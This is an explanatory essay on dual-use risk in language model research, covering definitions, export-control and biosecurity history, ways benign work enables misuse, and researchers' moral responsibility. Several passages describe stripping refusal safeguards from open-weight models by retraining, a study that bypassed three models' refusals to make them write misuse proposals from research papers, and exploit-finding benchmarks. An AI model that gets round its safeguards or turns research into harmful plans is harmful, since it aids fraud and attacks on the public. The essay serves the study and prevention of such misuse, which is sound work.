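# Dual-use risks in large language model research and the duty to plan harm mitigation in advance

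## What does dual use mean in language model research?

Dual use is the capacity of work done for a legitimate purpose to serve a harmful one as well. Nuclear physics is the standard twentieth-century example, since the same knowledge led to both reactors and bombs. Biology is a later example, and research on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and writing assistants, is a more recent one. A model that drafts a polite letter to a landlord can also draft a fraudulent one to a pensioner, though its developers may have intended only legitimate uses. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked researchers to watch for such cases and to set aside part of their effort for reducing the harm. What this requires in practice depends largely on what counts as dual use, and researchers disagree about that.

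A language model is a program trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each token (a word or part of a word) is to come next. To produce whole pages, it repeatedly chooses a token, adds it to the passage and computes again. The program stores what it has learned in its parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to reduce prediction errors. The models that Bender and colleagues list include Google's BERT, with 340 million weights, and Switch-C, with about 1.6 trillion.

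Training usually has two stages. Pretraining trains the model to predict text, using an enormous general collection (570 gigabytes for OpenAI's GPT-3), and costs more than most research groups can afford. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of examples for a particular purpose, such as summarising court judgments or answering questions politely. It costs far less, and anyone who has the weights can do it, for purposes the original developer never considered. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Weights are one kind of research artefact, which is anything a project produces that others can use. Other kinds include datasets, code, benchmarks (standard tests) and published findings.

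### From export licences to the laboratory

Hähnel (2024), in *Conceptualizing dual use*, traces the term to export control, where officials needed a word for civilian goods that an army might also want. According to *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), the US Office of Technology Assessment coined it in the 1990s to stress that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had peaceful uses, which is roughly the reverse of today's emphasis. The European Community had a common regime for exports of dual-use goods by December 1994, according to a paper from the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2021). The regulation now in force covers items, including software, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". Its definition of an exporter includes a researcher who sends a listed item abroad electronically, according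 to EUR-Lex's official summary, *Dual-use export controls*.

Software has never fit well on such lists. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) recount in *Creative Uses of IT* that encryption was the first information technology governments regulated as dual-use. The United States restricted encryption exports after the Second World War because armies were the main customers. When the web arrived and ordinary people wanted secure messages, the government had to exempt mass-market products.

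In the life sciences the worry took a different form. Two events in 2001 brought it to policymakers' attention, according to the bioethics article *Dual-use decision making*. Australian scientists whose work might have helped control rodent plagues engineered a strain of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice, and readers could see the implications for related viruses that infect people. Later that year someone posted anthrax to senators and journalists, infecting twenty-two people and killing five. Neither event involved an army. The concern was that a result, even if it was only a published method, could do great damage in anybody's hands.

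In June 2007, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, established the category "dual use research of concern". NSABB's *Summary, Dual-Use Issues Roundtable* (2007) defines it as research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, crops, animals, the environment or materiel. Most life-science research arguably has some potential for dual use, as NSABB's *International Roundtable on Dual Use Life Sciences Research* acknowledges, so the definition needs these qualifiers to separate research of concern from the rest.

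Even so, the distinction has been hard to maintain. In July 2026 the White House replaced its 2024 policy on high-risk life sciences research with one that denies federal money to "dangerous gain-of-function" work (experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous) and to certain research abroad. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness agency, calls the policies it replaces "complex and subjective". Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the new policy also sets up a group to monitor artificial intelligence in biology but does not ban its use.

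Writers on artificial intelligence inherited both meanings of "dual use". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines the term as covering both peaceful and military uses, and both beneficial and harmful ones. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, added a third usage, the "dual-use foundation model". *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) quotes the order's test, which is whether a model performs well at tasks that seriously endanger security or public health, such as helping non-experts towards chemical or biological weapons. Models that can only help with lesser harms, such as writing fake reviews or begging letters, would be unlikely to meet that test.

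Without some threshold, the term "dual use" covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) point out in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* that even a kitchen knife qualifies. Kitchen knives are used in at least half of knife crimes, and nobody blames the manufacturer. When van Miltenburg (2025) surveyed researchers who work on text generation for *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation*, one respondent called the question ridiculous and asked about the negative effects of matches, a hammer and a kitchen sink. One possible threshold is a link to weapons. The philosopher John Forge, quoted by Riebe and colleagues, counts an item as dual-use only if there is enough risk that someone will make or improvise a weapon with it. This definition would exclude a flood of forged news articles.

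Grinbaum and Adomaitis prefer a test of scale, which requires a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malevolent or negligent use. They conclude that powerful generative AI research, including research on language models, belongs in the category created for life-science research. They adapt NSABB's seven criteria, for example by replacing research that disrupts immunity with models that outpace fact-checking and detection tools. But NSABB's phrase was used to single out a few projects in a field where almost everything had some potential for misuse, and putting every powerful language model into the category loses that selectiveness. Their version also includes some things that are not misuse by anybody, such as hard-to-spot errors that a model inserts into legal or medical text.

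### Two definitions and three cases

Van Miltenburg credits Hovy and Spruit with bringing the term "dual use" into natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) wrote that even when researchers mean no harm, their experiments "can still have unintended consequences that negatively affect people's lives". Most of their examples pair a beneficial use with a harmful one. Statistical analysis of writing style can help trace the origin of a historic text, but it can also identify an anonymous dissenter. Classifiers that decode slang are useful to censors, and the techniques that detect fake reviews can also be used to write them.

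In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) objected that this definition excludes malicious reuse. They drew on a survey of the field to define dual use as the "malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts that were developed ...".

The objection looks mistaken, because Hovy and Spruit are talking about the researcher's intentions. When a censor uses a slang classifier, the researcher who built it did not intend that result, even though the censor did. Hovy and Spruit also urge more awareness of how "other people appropriate NLP technology for their own purposes". Van Miltenburg likewise reads their definition as the broader one, and adopts it for that reason. Malicious reuse is therefore part of what Hovy and Spruit describe, and the disagreement is over whether the rest should also be called dual use.

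A translation system may turn every doctor into a man and every nurse into a woman because it learned to do so from its training text, without anyone planning it. Hovy and Spruit would count this as dual use because it harms people. Kaffee and colleagues explicitly exclude gender disparities in translation as an unintended secondary harm. The two definitions differ in the same way on plain errors. Bender and colleagues cite the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after machine translation rendered "good morning" in his Facebook post as "attack them" in Hebrew.

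There is a practical reason to side with Kaffee and colleagues here. Fixing a bias or an error makes a translation model better at its job, but it doesn't prevent misuse, because a model that writes well is also more useful to a swindler. A laboratory that has audited its model for bias therefore still has to address misuse separately. The broad definition also tends to take in many other kinds of harm. Respondents to van Miltenburg's survey, which used it, listed the energy consumption of data centres, the loss of linguistic diversity and the livelihoods of creative workers. Van Miltenburg had to exclude some answers, such as the poor treatment of the crowdworkers who help to train models. That treatment is within researchers' control, so calling it dual use would understate their responsibility for it.

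A disinformation campaign run with a text generator meets Hovy and Spruit's definition of dual use because the developers did not intend it. It also meets Kaffee and colleagues' definition because the campaigners intentionally used a tool built for other purposes. The civil-and-military definition fits the case poorly unless an army runs the campaign. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) makes the general point that language tools are so widely available that civilians can abuse them in ways unrelated to warfare.

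Surveillance is harder to classify because the answer depends on what the tool was built for. Suppose a university group builds a classifier to study slang in online communities, and a ministry adopts it to find its critics. Both definitions seem to cover this case. But suppose a company builds the same classifier for the ministry. Kaffee and colleagues exclude tasks whose primary use is harmful, such as predicting whether an offender will reoffend, and finding a ministry's critics surely belongs in that category. Hovy and Spruit's wording doesn't cover this second case either, at least where the harm is the purpose.

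Excluding a tool from the definition of dual use does not excuse it. If its main use is harmful, there is no good use to protect, and the question is whether to build it at all. But someone has to judge what the main use is, and a court that buys recidivism software would presumably disagree with Kaffee and colleagues, who define dual use in a way that assumes the software's main use is harmful.

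Their account of harm causes a further difficulty because their definition covers violence but not sanction, by which they mean violence that those in power regard as justified, such as a penalty for breaking a regulation. On a strict reading, a ministry that tracks its critics under a valid statute does no harm in their sense, and the definition no longer covers even the university's classifier. They can hardly have intended this, since government surveillance is among the harms that their respondents named most often.

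European export law avoids this problem by considering an item's likely use rather than its maker's purpose. According to EUR-Lex, exporters need authorisation for cybersurveillance items likely to be used for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Enforcement can fail, however. Riebe and colleagues describe how the Turkish government used the German spyware FinFisher in 2016 and 2017 although Germany had not approved the export.

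Some systems change their use without anyone diverting them. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with teams of people and robot swarms in disaster relief, gives the example of flood mapping that later supports border surveillance. It would be hard to say when that became misuse, or even to agree that it had. Hähnel argues on similar grounds that an assessment has to consider the social setting as well as the object's properties and its users' intentions.

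The narrower definition is still usable, but it needs revision. It makes sense to reserve the word "misuse" for the deliberate use of a model, dataset, method or finding to cause harm, whether or not the law permits it, and to treat accident, error and bias as separate problems with separate remedies.

### The request of 2021

Bender and colleagues' paper is mainly about the size of language models and does not define dual use. They argue that ever larger models use too much energy, cost too much money, learn from more text than anyone can document, and produce fluent prose for which nobody is accountable. They call a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning" a "stochastic parrot". In Section 7, they urge researchers to plan carefully before they build anything. Dual use comes up near the end of that section, in reply to an objection they raise themselves,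 that the field might sacrifice benefits to marginalised people if it stopped pursuing larger models.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses speech recognition as its test case. Better language models had improved speech recognition, which means better automatic captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The paper's preferred answer is that captioning may not need the largest models, which were too big and too slow for near-real-time use. It adds that most languages lack terabytes of text, and that the fact that large models help does not show that nothing else would. If large models do prove critical, the paper says, researchers should recognise a dual-use problem and look for ways to limit the harm from deceptive synthetic text while keeping the models for speech recognition. It asks whether watermarking or regulation could help. A footnote cautions that automatic captions may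 never be good enough to replace human ones, and that some Deaf communities prefer human captioning together with a sign-language interpreter.

This is a slightly odd example of dual use, and useful for that reason. The harm comes from other people using the same kind of model for another purpose, not from anyone repurposing the captioning system, so the dual-use technology is the underlying language model. The paper also covers harms other than misuse. It earlier describes extremists who fill a message board with generated posts to make recruits feel they have company, but it also discusses mistranslation and the prejudice that models absorb. In this respect, Bender and colleagues are closer to Hovy and Spruit.

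The section closes with a list of things researchers should make time for. The last two are staying alert to dual-use scenarios and "allocating research effort to harm mitigation in such cases". Harm mitigation, applied to misuse, means any measure that makes the misuse less likely or less harmful.

Bender and colleagues offered mitigation as a fallback in case large models turned out to be needed, and the field went on to build larger ones. In 2021, language models could stay on a topic for a few paragraphs. They can now complete programming jobs of a day or more and prove theorems that mathematicians had long failed to prove, and over a billion people use AI. With so many people relying on these models, mitigation is the main option left.

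The request is very short and specifies neither an amount nor a method. Anyone acting on it must first decide what a plan for misuse should contain and how early to draw it up. Researchers also differ on who should do the work. Hovy and Spruit thought dual-use problems "hardly addressable on the level of the individual researcher", whereas Bender and colleagues ask researchers to spend their own time on them. In their conclusion, Bender and colleagues want the effects of human-imitating systems understood well enough to "block foreseeable harm to society", and how much that demands depends on how much of the harm can be foreseen.

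## How does ordinary research produce the means of harm?

Researchers can foresee misuse more easily if they know how harmless work usually leads to it. Work on language models leads to misuse in five main ways. Training on a huge general collection of text gives a model skills that nobody chose. Some skills serve attackers and defenders equally well. A system that steers away from a bad property can often steer towards it instead. Anyone who holds a finished model can retrain it cheaply. And protective work, such as a test for dangerous abilities, can help the people it is supposed to stop. One project may involve several of these.

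### Skills that nobody chose

The developer of a language model chooses the pretraining text but not the individual skills the model learns from it. A model that has learned from enough code to write good software has also learned a lot about how software fails.

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, or working attacks, that used them. Anthropic had not explicitly trained the model to do this, and the paper attributes the skill to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". In a test using Firefox flaws found by an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, that model produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts,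 while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found that Mythos Preview carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks in controlled tests, whereas the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginners' tasks.

A developer can leave dangerous material out of a model's training and still produce much of the dangerous skill. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, tried to leave such material out when training its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. Moonshot's filter may have missed some of the material, or general programming ability may raise scores on the test.

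A list of intended uses is a poor guide to what a model can do. Grinbaum and Adomaitis write that a model's potential for misuse exists even when its users are unaware of it. Developers can test only for skills that somebody has thought of, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis worry most about misuses that current tests do not look for.

### One skill, two uses

People who want to fix a program and people who want to break into it look for flaws in the same way. They read the code, guess where it might go wrong and run it to check. They act differently only after they find a flaw, when the first group reports it so that the program's maintainers can fix it and the other group writes an exploit.

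In March 2026, Anthropic researchers wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. By April they had Mythos Preview, and Carlini and colleagues concluded that the improvements that make a model better at patching also make it better at exploiting. The earlier imbalance, which favored defenders, was apparently a stage in the models' development that a developer could not count on preserving.

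The overlap also makes filters hard to design. Refusing every request to look for flaws would block maintainers as well as attackers, so a filter has to distinguish between them if maintainers are to be let through. Anthropic says this is why safeguards that are both strong and precise are difficult to build. In the meantime, it has restricted access to the model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the first users were a group of large technology companies and other partners, along with over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software.

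Fuzzers, which are programs that feed random input to other software until it crashes, offer a precedent for optimism. When they first came into wide use, some people feared that they would help attackers find flaws faster. They did, but they are now an essential part of defence. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to eventually favour defenders too, though they concede that attackers could have the advantage for a while. Their employer sells such models, which is a reason for some caution about the forecast. Defenders' work is also slower, because someone has to confirm each flaw, report it, write the repair and get users to install it. When Carlini and colleagues published, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

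### A reversed objective

The best-known demonstration of the third route used drug-discovery software rather than a language model. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, looks for treatments for rare and communicable diseases. Its software proposes new molecules, and other programs score them higher if they seem likely to act on the intended target in the body and lower if they seem likely to be poisonous.

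A Swiss government laboratory that works on protection against chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how such software might be misused. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 commentary by the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, admits that "the thought had never previously struck us". The company had not considered misuse even when it worked on Ebola and neurotoxins.

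To prepare the talk, the company changed the scoring to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it. In less than six hours, the software produced 40,000 molecules that scored within the range the team had set. These included known chemical weapons absent from the training data, and new molecules that the software predicted to be even more toxic. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* adds that the run needed only open data, a little programming and a 2015 Mac. Urbina found it surreal how closely the exercise resembled the company's normal work.

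The team did not make any of the molecules or use the computer to narrow the list. They left details of the method out of the commentary, and the Swiss laboratory checked the text before they submitted it. The journal's editor and reviewers then cut more. In later slides, Ekins still asks whether they should have published at all.

It is less clear how close this came to a weapon. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar, told Scientific American that in past weapons programmes, what looked possible in theory had repeatedly proved impossible in practice. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) makes a related point about computational drug design in general, that a molecule that satisfies a model may be physically impossible, or nobody may be able to make it. The 40,000 molecules are therefore candidates whose toxicity is only predicted. However, *Artificial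 intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (King's College London, 2022) quotes the commentary's warning that many companies make molecules to order, with few checks.

In *A different shade of grey*, the data scientist Chris von Csefalvay (2022) objected that the world already has enough chemical weapons without computer-designed ones. This is an argument about marginal risk, the risk that something adds to what existed without it. It has some force against the long list of new molecules, since a poisoner with a known recipe hardly needs a new one. It has less force against the point about method, which is that the company built a measure of harm to avoid harmful molecules, and the measure worked just as well for finding them.

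Many tools in language research, such as classifiers for abusive messages, detectors of machine-written text and benchmarks for social bias, produce a score that their makers want to either raise or lower. Someone with the opposite aim can use the same score, though how much it helps them will vary from case to case.

### Cheap adaptation

Because fine-tuning is so cheap, people who could never have built a model can still change what it does. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University published Alpaca, a model they described as "surprisingly small and easy/cheap to reproduce". They started with weights that Meta had paid to train, so Grinbaum and Adomaitis go too far when they take Alpaca as evidence that individuals and the smallest organisations can now replicate a foundation model, meaning a large general model that others build on. Alpaca showed that adapting a model is cheap once somebody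 else has released the trained weights, which makes releasing them the decision that matters.

Most adaptation is legitimate. According to Fortune (2026), the coding company Cursor used one of Moonshot's Kimi models to help build its own programming agent, Composer 2. Cursor could do this without Moonshot foreseeing the product, and someone could build a harmful product in the same way. TechInformed reports that the Kimi K3 licence permits use, modification and distribution. The conditions it describes concern separate agreements for companies that sell access to the model and branding on large commercial products, neither of which would deter criminal misuse.

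Safeguards are vulnerable for the same reason. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests, and further training can undo this. Forkast notes that people can quickly remove the safeguards from open-weight models and then run a copy offline, where nobody can monitor it. This may explain why Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data, since it is harder to teach a model a skill it lacks than to stop it from refusing to use one it has. Someone who holds the weights can still train the model on the kind of material that Moonshot took out, if they can find it and pay for the computing.

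That cost is a real limit for the largest models. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro in the class of models with about three trillion parameters. Models of that size are far too large to run on a home computer, but a fraudster who only needs persuasive letters can use a much smaller one.

### Protective work that attackers can use

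Some research meant to reduce misuse also produces something an attacker would want. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, advice for students from a training organisation, gives several examples. A benchmark that measures whether models can help with dangerous biology lets developers restrict the worst ones, but it would also show a malicious person which model to use. A detailed report from a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, lists the system's gaps. A scenario that helps defenders set priorities can serve as instructions if it leaks. BlueDot presents these as possibilities and cites no case of an attacker exploiting one.

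Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built the ExploitBench benchmark from 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser to measure how far a model gets towards a working exploit. The Decoder reports that the British and American governments' testing institutes used it on Kimi K3. They found that the model was well behind the leading American models but ahead of other open-weight ones, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Governments need this information, but it could also help attackers find a model without effective safeguards. Agents built to probe software for flaws make the problem worse because they carry out the task as well as measuring it.

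Software patches provide the clearest evidence, because their purpose is purely protective. A patch repairs a flaw, but anyone can compare the old version with the new one to see what changed, and many machines will not have the repair yet. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the patch "a roadmap to the bug" and attributes a large share of real-world harm to flaws that have already been disclosed. Using a patch to work out an exploit used to take an expert some time, but *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (Axios, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview can now do in hours what used to take weeks. Publishing a patch has therefore become more dangerous because of a model that other people built for other reasons, even though the patch reveals no more than it did before. Still, nobody would suggest that maintainers stop publishing patches.

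### From harmless papers to harmful proposals

A model that can turn a patch into an attack might also turn an ordinary research paper into a plan for misuse. Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026), using 51 recent computational linguistics papers chosen because their methods, data or tools looked open to abuse. The papers came from five areas: text generation, interpretability, systems that combine text with images or sound, ethics and bias, and information retrieval.

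The researchers gave each paper to three models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, xAI's Grok-3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, after bypassing their refusals. Each model identified what someone could misuse in the paper, wrote a malicious research question and developed it into a full proposal with a literature review, a hypothesis, a method and expected results. The three models then marked all 153 proposals, including their own, from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. The overall score was the average of the three marks.

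One of the 51 papers presented a benchmark for detecting social bias in language models. GPT-4.1 proposed using the benchmark to find biases it would miss and exploiting them for covert manipulation. The proposal scored 5 for harmfulness and 4 on each of the other two criteria, an average of 4.33.

All three models produced proposals for all five areas. The average scores were high but depended heavily on the judge. GPT-4.1 gave averages between 4.39 and 4.48, Grok-3 between 3.96 and 4.09, and Gemini between 3.54 and 3.79. Gemini's scores for individual proposals ranged from 2.33 to 4.67, while GPT-4.1's never fell below 3.67. The judges agreed most on harmfulness. One proposal did not name its dataset, which Gemini and Grok-3 flagged but GPT-4.1 did not.

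Hashemi and colleagues conclude that language models cannot yet judge such proposals reliably and that people need to assess them. They also suspect that the models favour their own proposals, and the average scores partly support this. Grok-3 and Gemini each gave their own proposals the highest average score, though Grok-3's margin was only 0.02. GPT-4.1, however, scored Gemini's proposals higher than its own.

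The judges' unreliability also weakens the evidence that the proposals are technically sound, because that evidence consists of the judges' marks, and no human expert checked them. The models found something to misuse in every area, which is unsurprising because the researchers had selected the papers for that purpose. The study does show that these models, which newer ones have since overtaken, could produce a plausible-looking misuse proposal from a harmless paper on request.

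Nobody carried out any of the proposals, so whether they would work is unknown. Where a real project would run experiments, the model made up sample inputs and outputs and predicted what would go wrong. An untested proposal can assume that a dataset is good enough, that a filter will fail and that the public will believe what it reads, and any of these assumptions could be false. The study also did not measure uplift, which is how much better a person does a harmful task with a model than with the other means available. A competent propagandist might have come up with the same proposals without the model.

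### What researchers can take back

Research artefacts differ in who can reuse them and in what their makers can do about it later.

| Artefact | Who can reuse it | Skill needed | Can its makers recall it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Anyone who can download them and pay for the hardware | Little to run the model, more to retrain it | No. Copies work offline |
| Data | Anyone who trains models or wants to search the contents | Little for searching, moderate for training | They can delete the original, but copies remain |
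| Code | Anyone who can run it, often with a model's help | Little for a finished tool, more for a research prototype | They can delete the original, but copies remain until they no longer run on newer systems |
| Benchmark | Anyone who wants to compare models or train one in the skill it measures | Moderate | No, apart from test questions that they never released |
| Published finding | Anyone who can understand it | Anything from very little to an expert's | No, though repairing a flaw can make a finding about it useless |

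Nearly all the answers in the last column are some form of no, so control has to come before release. A developer that keeps its weights and lets people use the model through its own servers can still shut out an abuser, and the drug-discovery team recommended this arrangement for models in their field. Researchers can also delay publishing their findings. Carlini and colleagues published a cryptographic fingerprint for each of many of the flaws they could not yet discuss. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the flaw but will let them prove later that they knew of it, and they have promised to release the details after the maintainers have had time to repair it.

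The entries in the skill column are more likely to change than those in the last column. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. As models improve, people without expertise become able to misuse artefacts that only experts could misuse before, including some that researchers released years ago, assuming hardly anyone could do much with them.

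### The hammer objection

One respondent to van Miltenburg's survey compared text generation to a hammer. Another similarly accepted that someone could use it maliciously, "like any other technology", but saw nothing specific to the field. Van Miltenburg replied that society pays academics to acquire and share knowledge, and that this privilege obliges them to ask how their work affects other people. This is a good reason for researchers to think about consequences, but it does not answer the objection that asking about misuse is useless if every object can be misused.

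The objection's premise, that almost any artefact has some harmful use, is correct, and a rule that demanded a plan for every one would mostly generate paperwork. In biology, for example, Grinbaum and Adomaitis describe guidance that asked scientists to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible", across fourteen categories of damage. They think such language suits lawyers better than working biologists, and partly blame it for the guidance's failure to make a lasting impact.

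The most obvious difference between a hammer and a language model is scale, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis start there. A hammer can kill, and the shop cannot recall it, but it injures one person at a time and every blow takes effort. A text generator can write to a million pensioners with little more effort than it takes to write to one.

A low skill requirement matters too, but the hammer example shows that it is not enough by itself. It matters when an artefact removes the need for a skill that used to keep most people out. Breaking into a well-defended computer took years of training, so a model that does it on request adds many potential attackers. Irreversibility is not enough by itself either, because every published paper is irreversible. But it makes mistakes more serious, so a group that cannot withdraw an artefact has to think through the risks before releasing it. Severity can make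 up for a lack of scale, since one successful chemical attack would justify precautions that a thousand fake restaurant reviews would not.

A reasonable rule would require a mitigation plan when two conditions are met. The possible harm must be large, either in the number of victims or in how severely each is harmed, and the artefact must either let people cause that harm who previously lacked the skill or be impossible to withdraw. A hammer would not require a plan because the harm it can do is not large enough. Applying the rule still takes judgement, particularly about how much harm counts as large.

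Grinbaum and Adomaitis identify some of the same features by adapting biology's seven criteria for research of concern to language models. They replace the criterion about widening the range of hosts a germ can infect with one about low cost widening the range of people who can attack. For the criterion about making a germ spread more easily, they point to text that appears faster than people can control it. They also note that nuclear technology needs rare materials and usually a government, whereas individuals and small companies can work with a language model. None of their seven criteria directly addresses whether anyone can undo a release, which is a serious omission for a field that publishes model weights.

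Grinbaum and Adomaitis apply the criteria to language model research as a whole. They accept that the dual-use label would have little force, because governments enforce it mainly through research grants and the big developers rely on private money, but they value it partly as a symbol of political awareness. A research group deciding what to do next will find the criteria more useful if it applies them to its own project.

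A group that fine-tunes a small, widely available model to summarise court judgments probably needs only a few minutes to consider misuse, because the result gives a swindler nothing that the original model did not. A group building a new benchmark of working attacks on common software needs a plan before anyone writes the first test, because the possible harm is large, other people can use the benchmark to choose or train a model for such attacks, and the group cannot take it back after release. The bias benchmark from the 2026 study falls between these cases. Its release is permanent and a manipulator might learn something from it, but turning it into a campaign would take skill, and nobody has shown that the campaign would work. Its makers could reasonably spend an afternoon considering the risk of misuse and then publish.

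## Are researchers responsible for what others do with their work?

A rule about which projects need a mitigation plan assumes that researchers have a duty to plan. Most philosophers who write about dual use think researchers bear some responsibility for how others use their work, though the duty they defend is fairly modest. Some scientists have concluded that they are not responsible for what others do with their research. On this view, the people who trained a language model are not responsible when a fraudster uses it to rob a pensioner, because they did not choose the victim or take the money.

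### The case for exemption

In 1947, two years after Hiroshima, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman argued that understanding nature takes everything people have, so scientists can accept no handicaps, and artificial limits on their tools or subject matter are "unthinkable". Heather Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, reads him as claiming that knowledge is so valuable that society must give up its other moral claims on the people who produce it. On this view, scientists must be free to choose their own projects and must not have to consider how their results might affect the world outside science.

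Thomas Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, uses "scientific isolationism" for the view that scientists need not consider how others might use their work. He cites Roger Guillemin, a Nobel laureate, who said that the misuse of knowledge was a matter for politicians, engineers and technologists. He also cites Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb and said that when you see something "technically sweet" you do it, and argue about what to do with it afterwards. Douglas distinguishes isolationism from the view that governments should leave scientists alone, because someone can oppose all censorship of research and still think that scientists should consider the consequences before they publish.

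The most attractive argument against holding researchers responsible is probably the one based on Marie Curie's remarks about radium. When she and others discovered it, nobody knew that hospitals would use it, and she concluded that scientists should do their work for its own sake. If good uses are so hard to predict, bad ones may be too. But some are easier to predict than others. Thomas Douglas points out that misuse is more likely when there is a clear way to turn a result into a weapon and there are groups known to want one. Researchers can therefore still make a useful assessment of the risk, although uncertainty makes it less reliable.

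Heather Douglas starts her reply to Bridgman by separating the duties everyone has from those that come with a role. Most roles, such as parenthood, add duties, but a few remove some. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, but only because the legal system gives other people the job of uncovering them. A scientist who claims a similar exemption must therefore show either that the work serves a good so important that nothing else counts, or that someone else reliably considers the harm it could do.

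Knowledge does not always come first. Controlled tests on people would be the best way to learn everything a chemical does to the human body, but nobody would volunteer their children for them. Thomas Douglas adds that if knowledge always came first, governments should pay for hospitals and schools only as far as these helped science. These examples refute Bridgman's claim as he stated it. A more cautious defender could answer that the scientist would harm the children directly, whereas in dual use other people do the harm later. Scientists' exemption from responsibility would then depend on somebody else dealing with those people.

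Heather Douglas doubts that anyone other than scientists could adequately take responsibility for the consequences of their research. Outsiders may be able to control a technology, but they have much less control over knowledge once it exists. Scientists also make important choices about methods and the interpretation of data that may never appear in the published report. Before the first test of a plutonium bomb, physicists worried that the explosion might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everyone. Hans Bethe showed that this could not happen. It is hard to see who outside the project could have thought of the risk. Developers of language models make similar choices when they decide what text to leave out of the training data, and an outsider who sees only the finished model is too late to influence those choices.

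However, Bethe was checking for an accident, and he was an expert on the physics that would have caused it. Misuse also depends on what criminals want and what they can already do, and a computational linguist may know little about either. So although the example shows that outsiders cannot assess the risks alone, it does not show that researchers can.

Her last argument is that scientists would lose nearly all their independence if society relieved them of the duty. The people who took it over would have to follow each project at every stage and have the power to change it, whereas ethics boards review a project only once. Scientists can therefore keep both the duty and their freedom, or give up both. This is a good answer to Bridgman, who wanted the freedom without the duty. It has less force for an engineer at a company where managers choose the projects and decide what to release. Seumas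 Miller, in a chapter of Rappert and Selgelid's *On the Dual Uses of Science and Ethics* (2013), notes that much scientific work takes place under such conditions. In those cases, more of the duty presumably belongs to the managers.

Bridgman's view is no longer the usual one. In *Scientific freedom and social responsibility* (2021), Heather Douglas reports that recent statements of scientists' duties tie the freedom to do research to social responsibility, whereas people in the later twentieth century mostly saw the two as opposed.

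### Reckless and negligent releases

Without an exemption, scientists have the same duties as everyone else regarding harm they do not intend. In Heather Douglas's account of these duties, which she takes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, someone is reckless if they knowingly create an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they create one unknowingly but through their own fault.

Her example is a landowner who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. If he doesn't think about how to control the fire, he is negligent and morally responsible for the damage beyond his property. If he knows that the fire may spread, decides not to care and lights it anyway, he is reckless. Taking a known risk is not always reckless, because some risks are justified. For example, a driver can be justified in speeding through a city to get an injured person to hospital, but not in speeding for fun.

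Suppose a university group trains a small model to copy a person's writing style from a few old letters, so that people who struggle to write after a stroke can still sound like themselves. Before the group puts the weights online, a doctoral student points out that a swindler could use the model to impersonate a victim's daughter. Her colleagues agree that this is likely and would be serious, but they have a conference deadline, so they release the weights without doing anything about it. They are reckless because they know about the risk and disregard it. If nobody had raised the problem, they would have been negligent, because it is easy to foresee that a program that imitates people could be used to impersonate them.

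The group might instead look into the problem and find that free models already imitate letters just as well. Or it might keep the weights private and offer the program through hospitals. It would still knowingly take some risk, but the risk would probably be justified.

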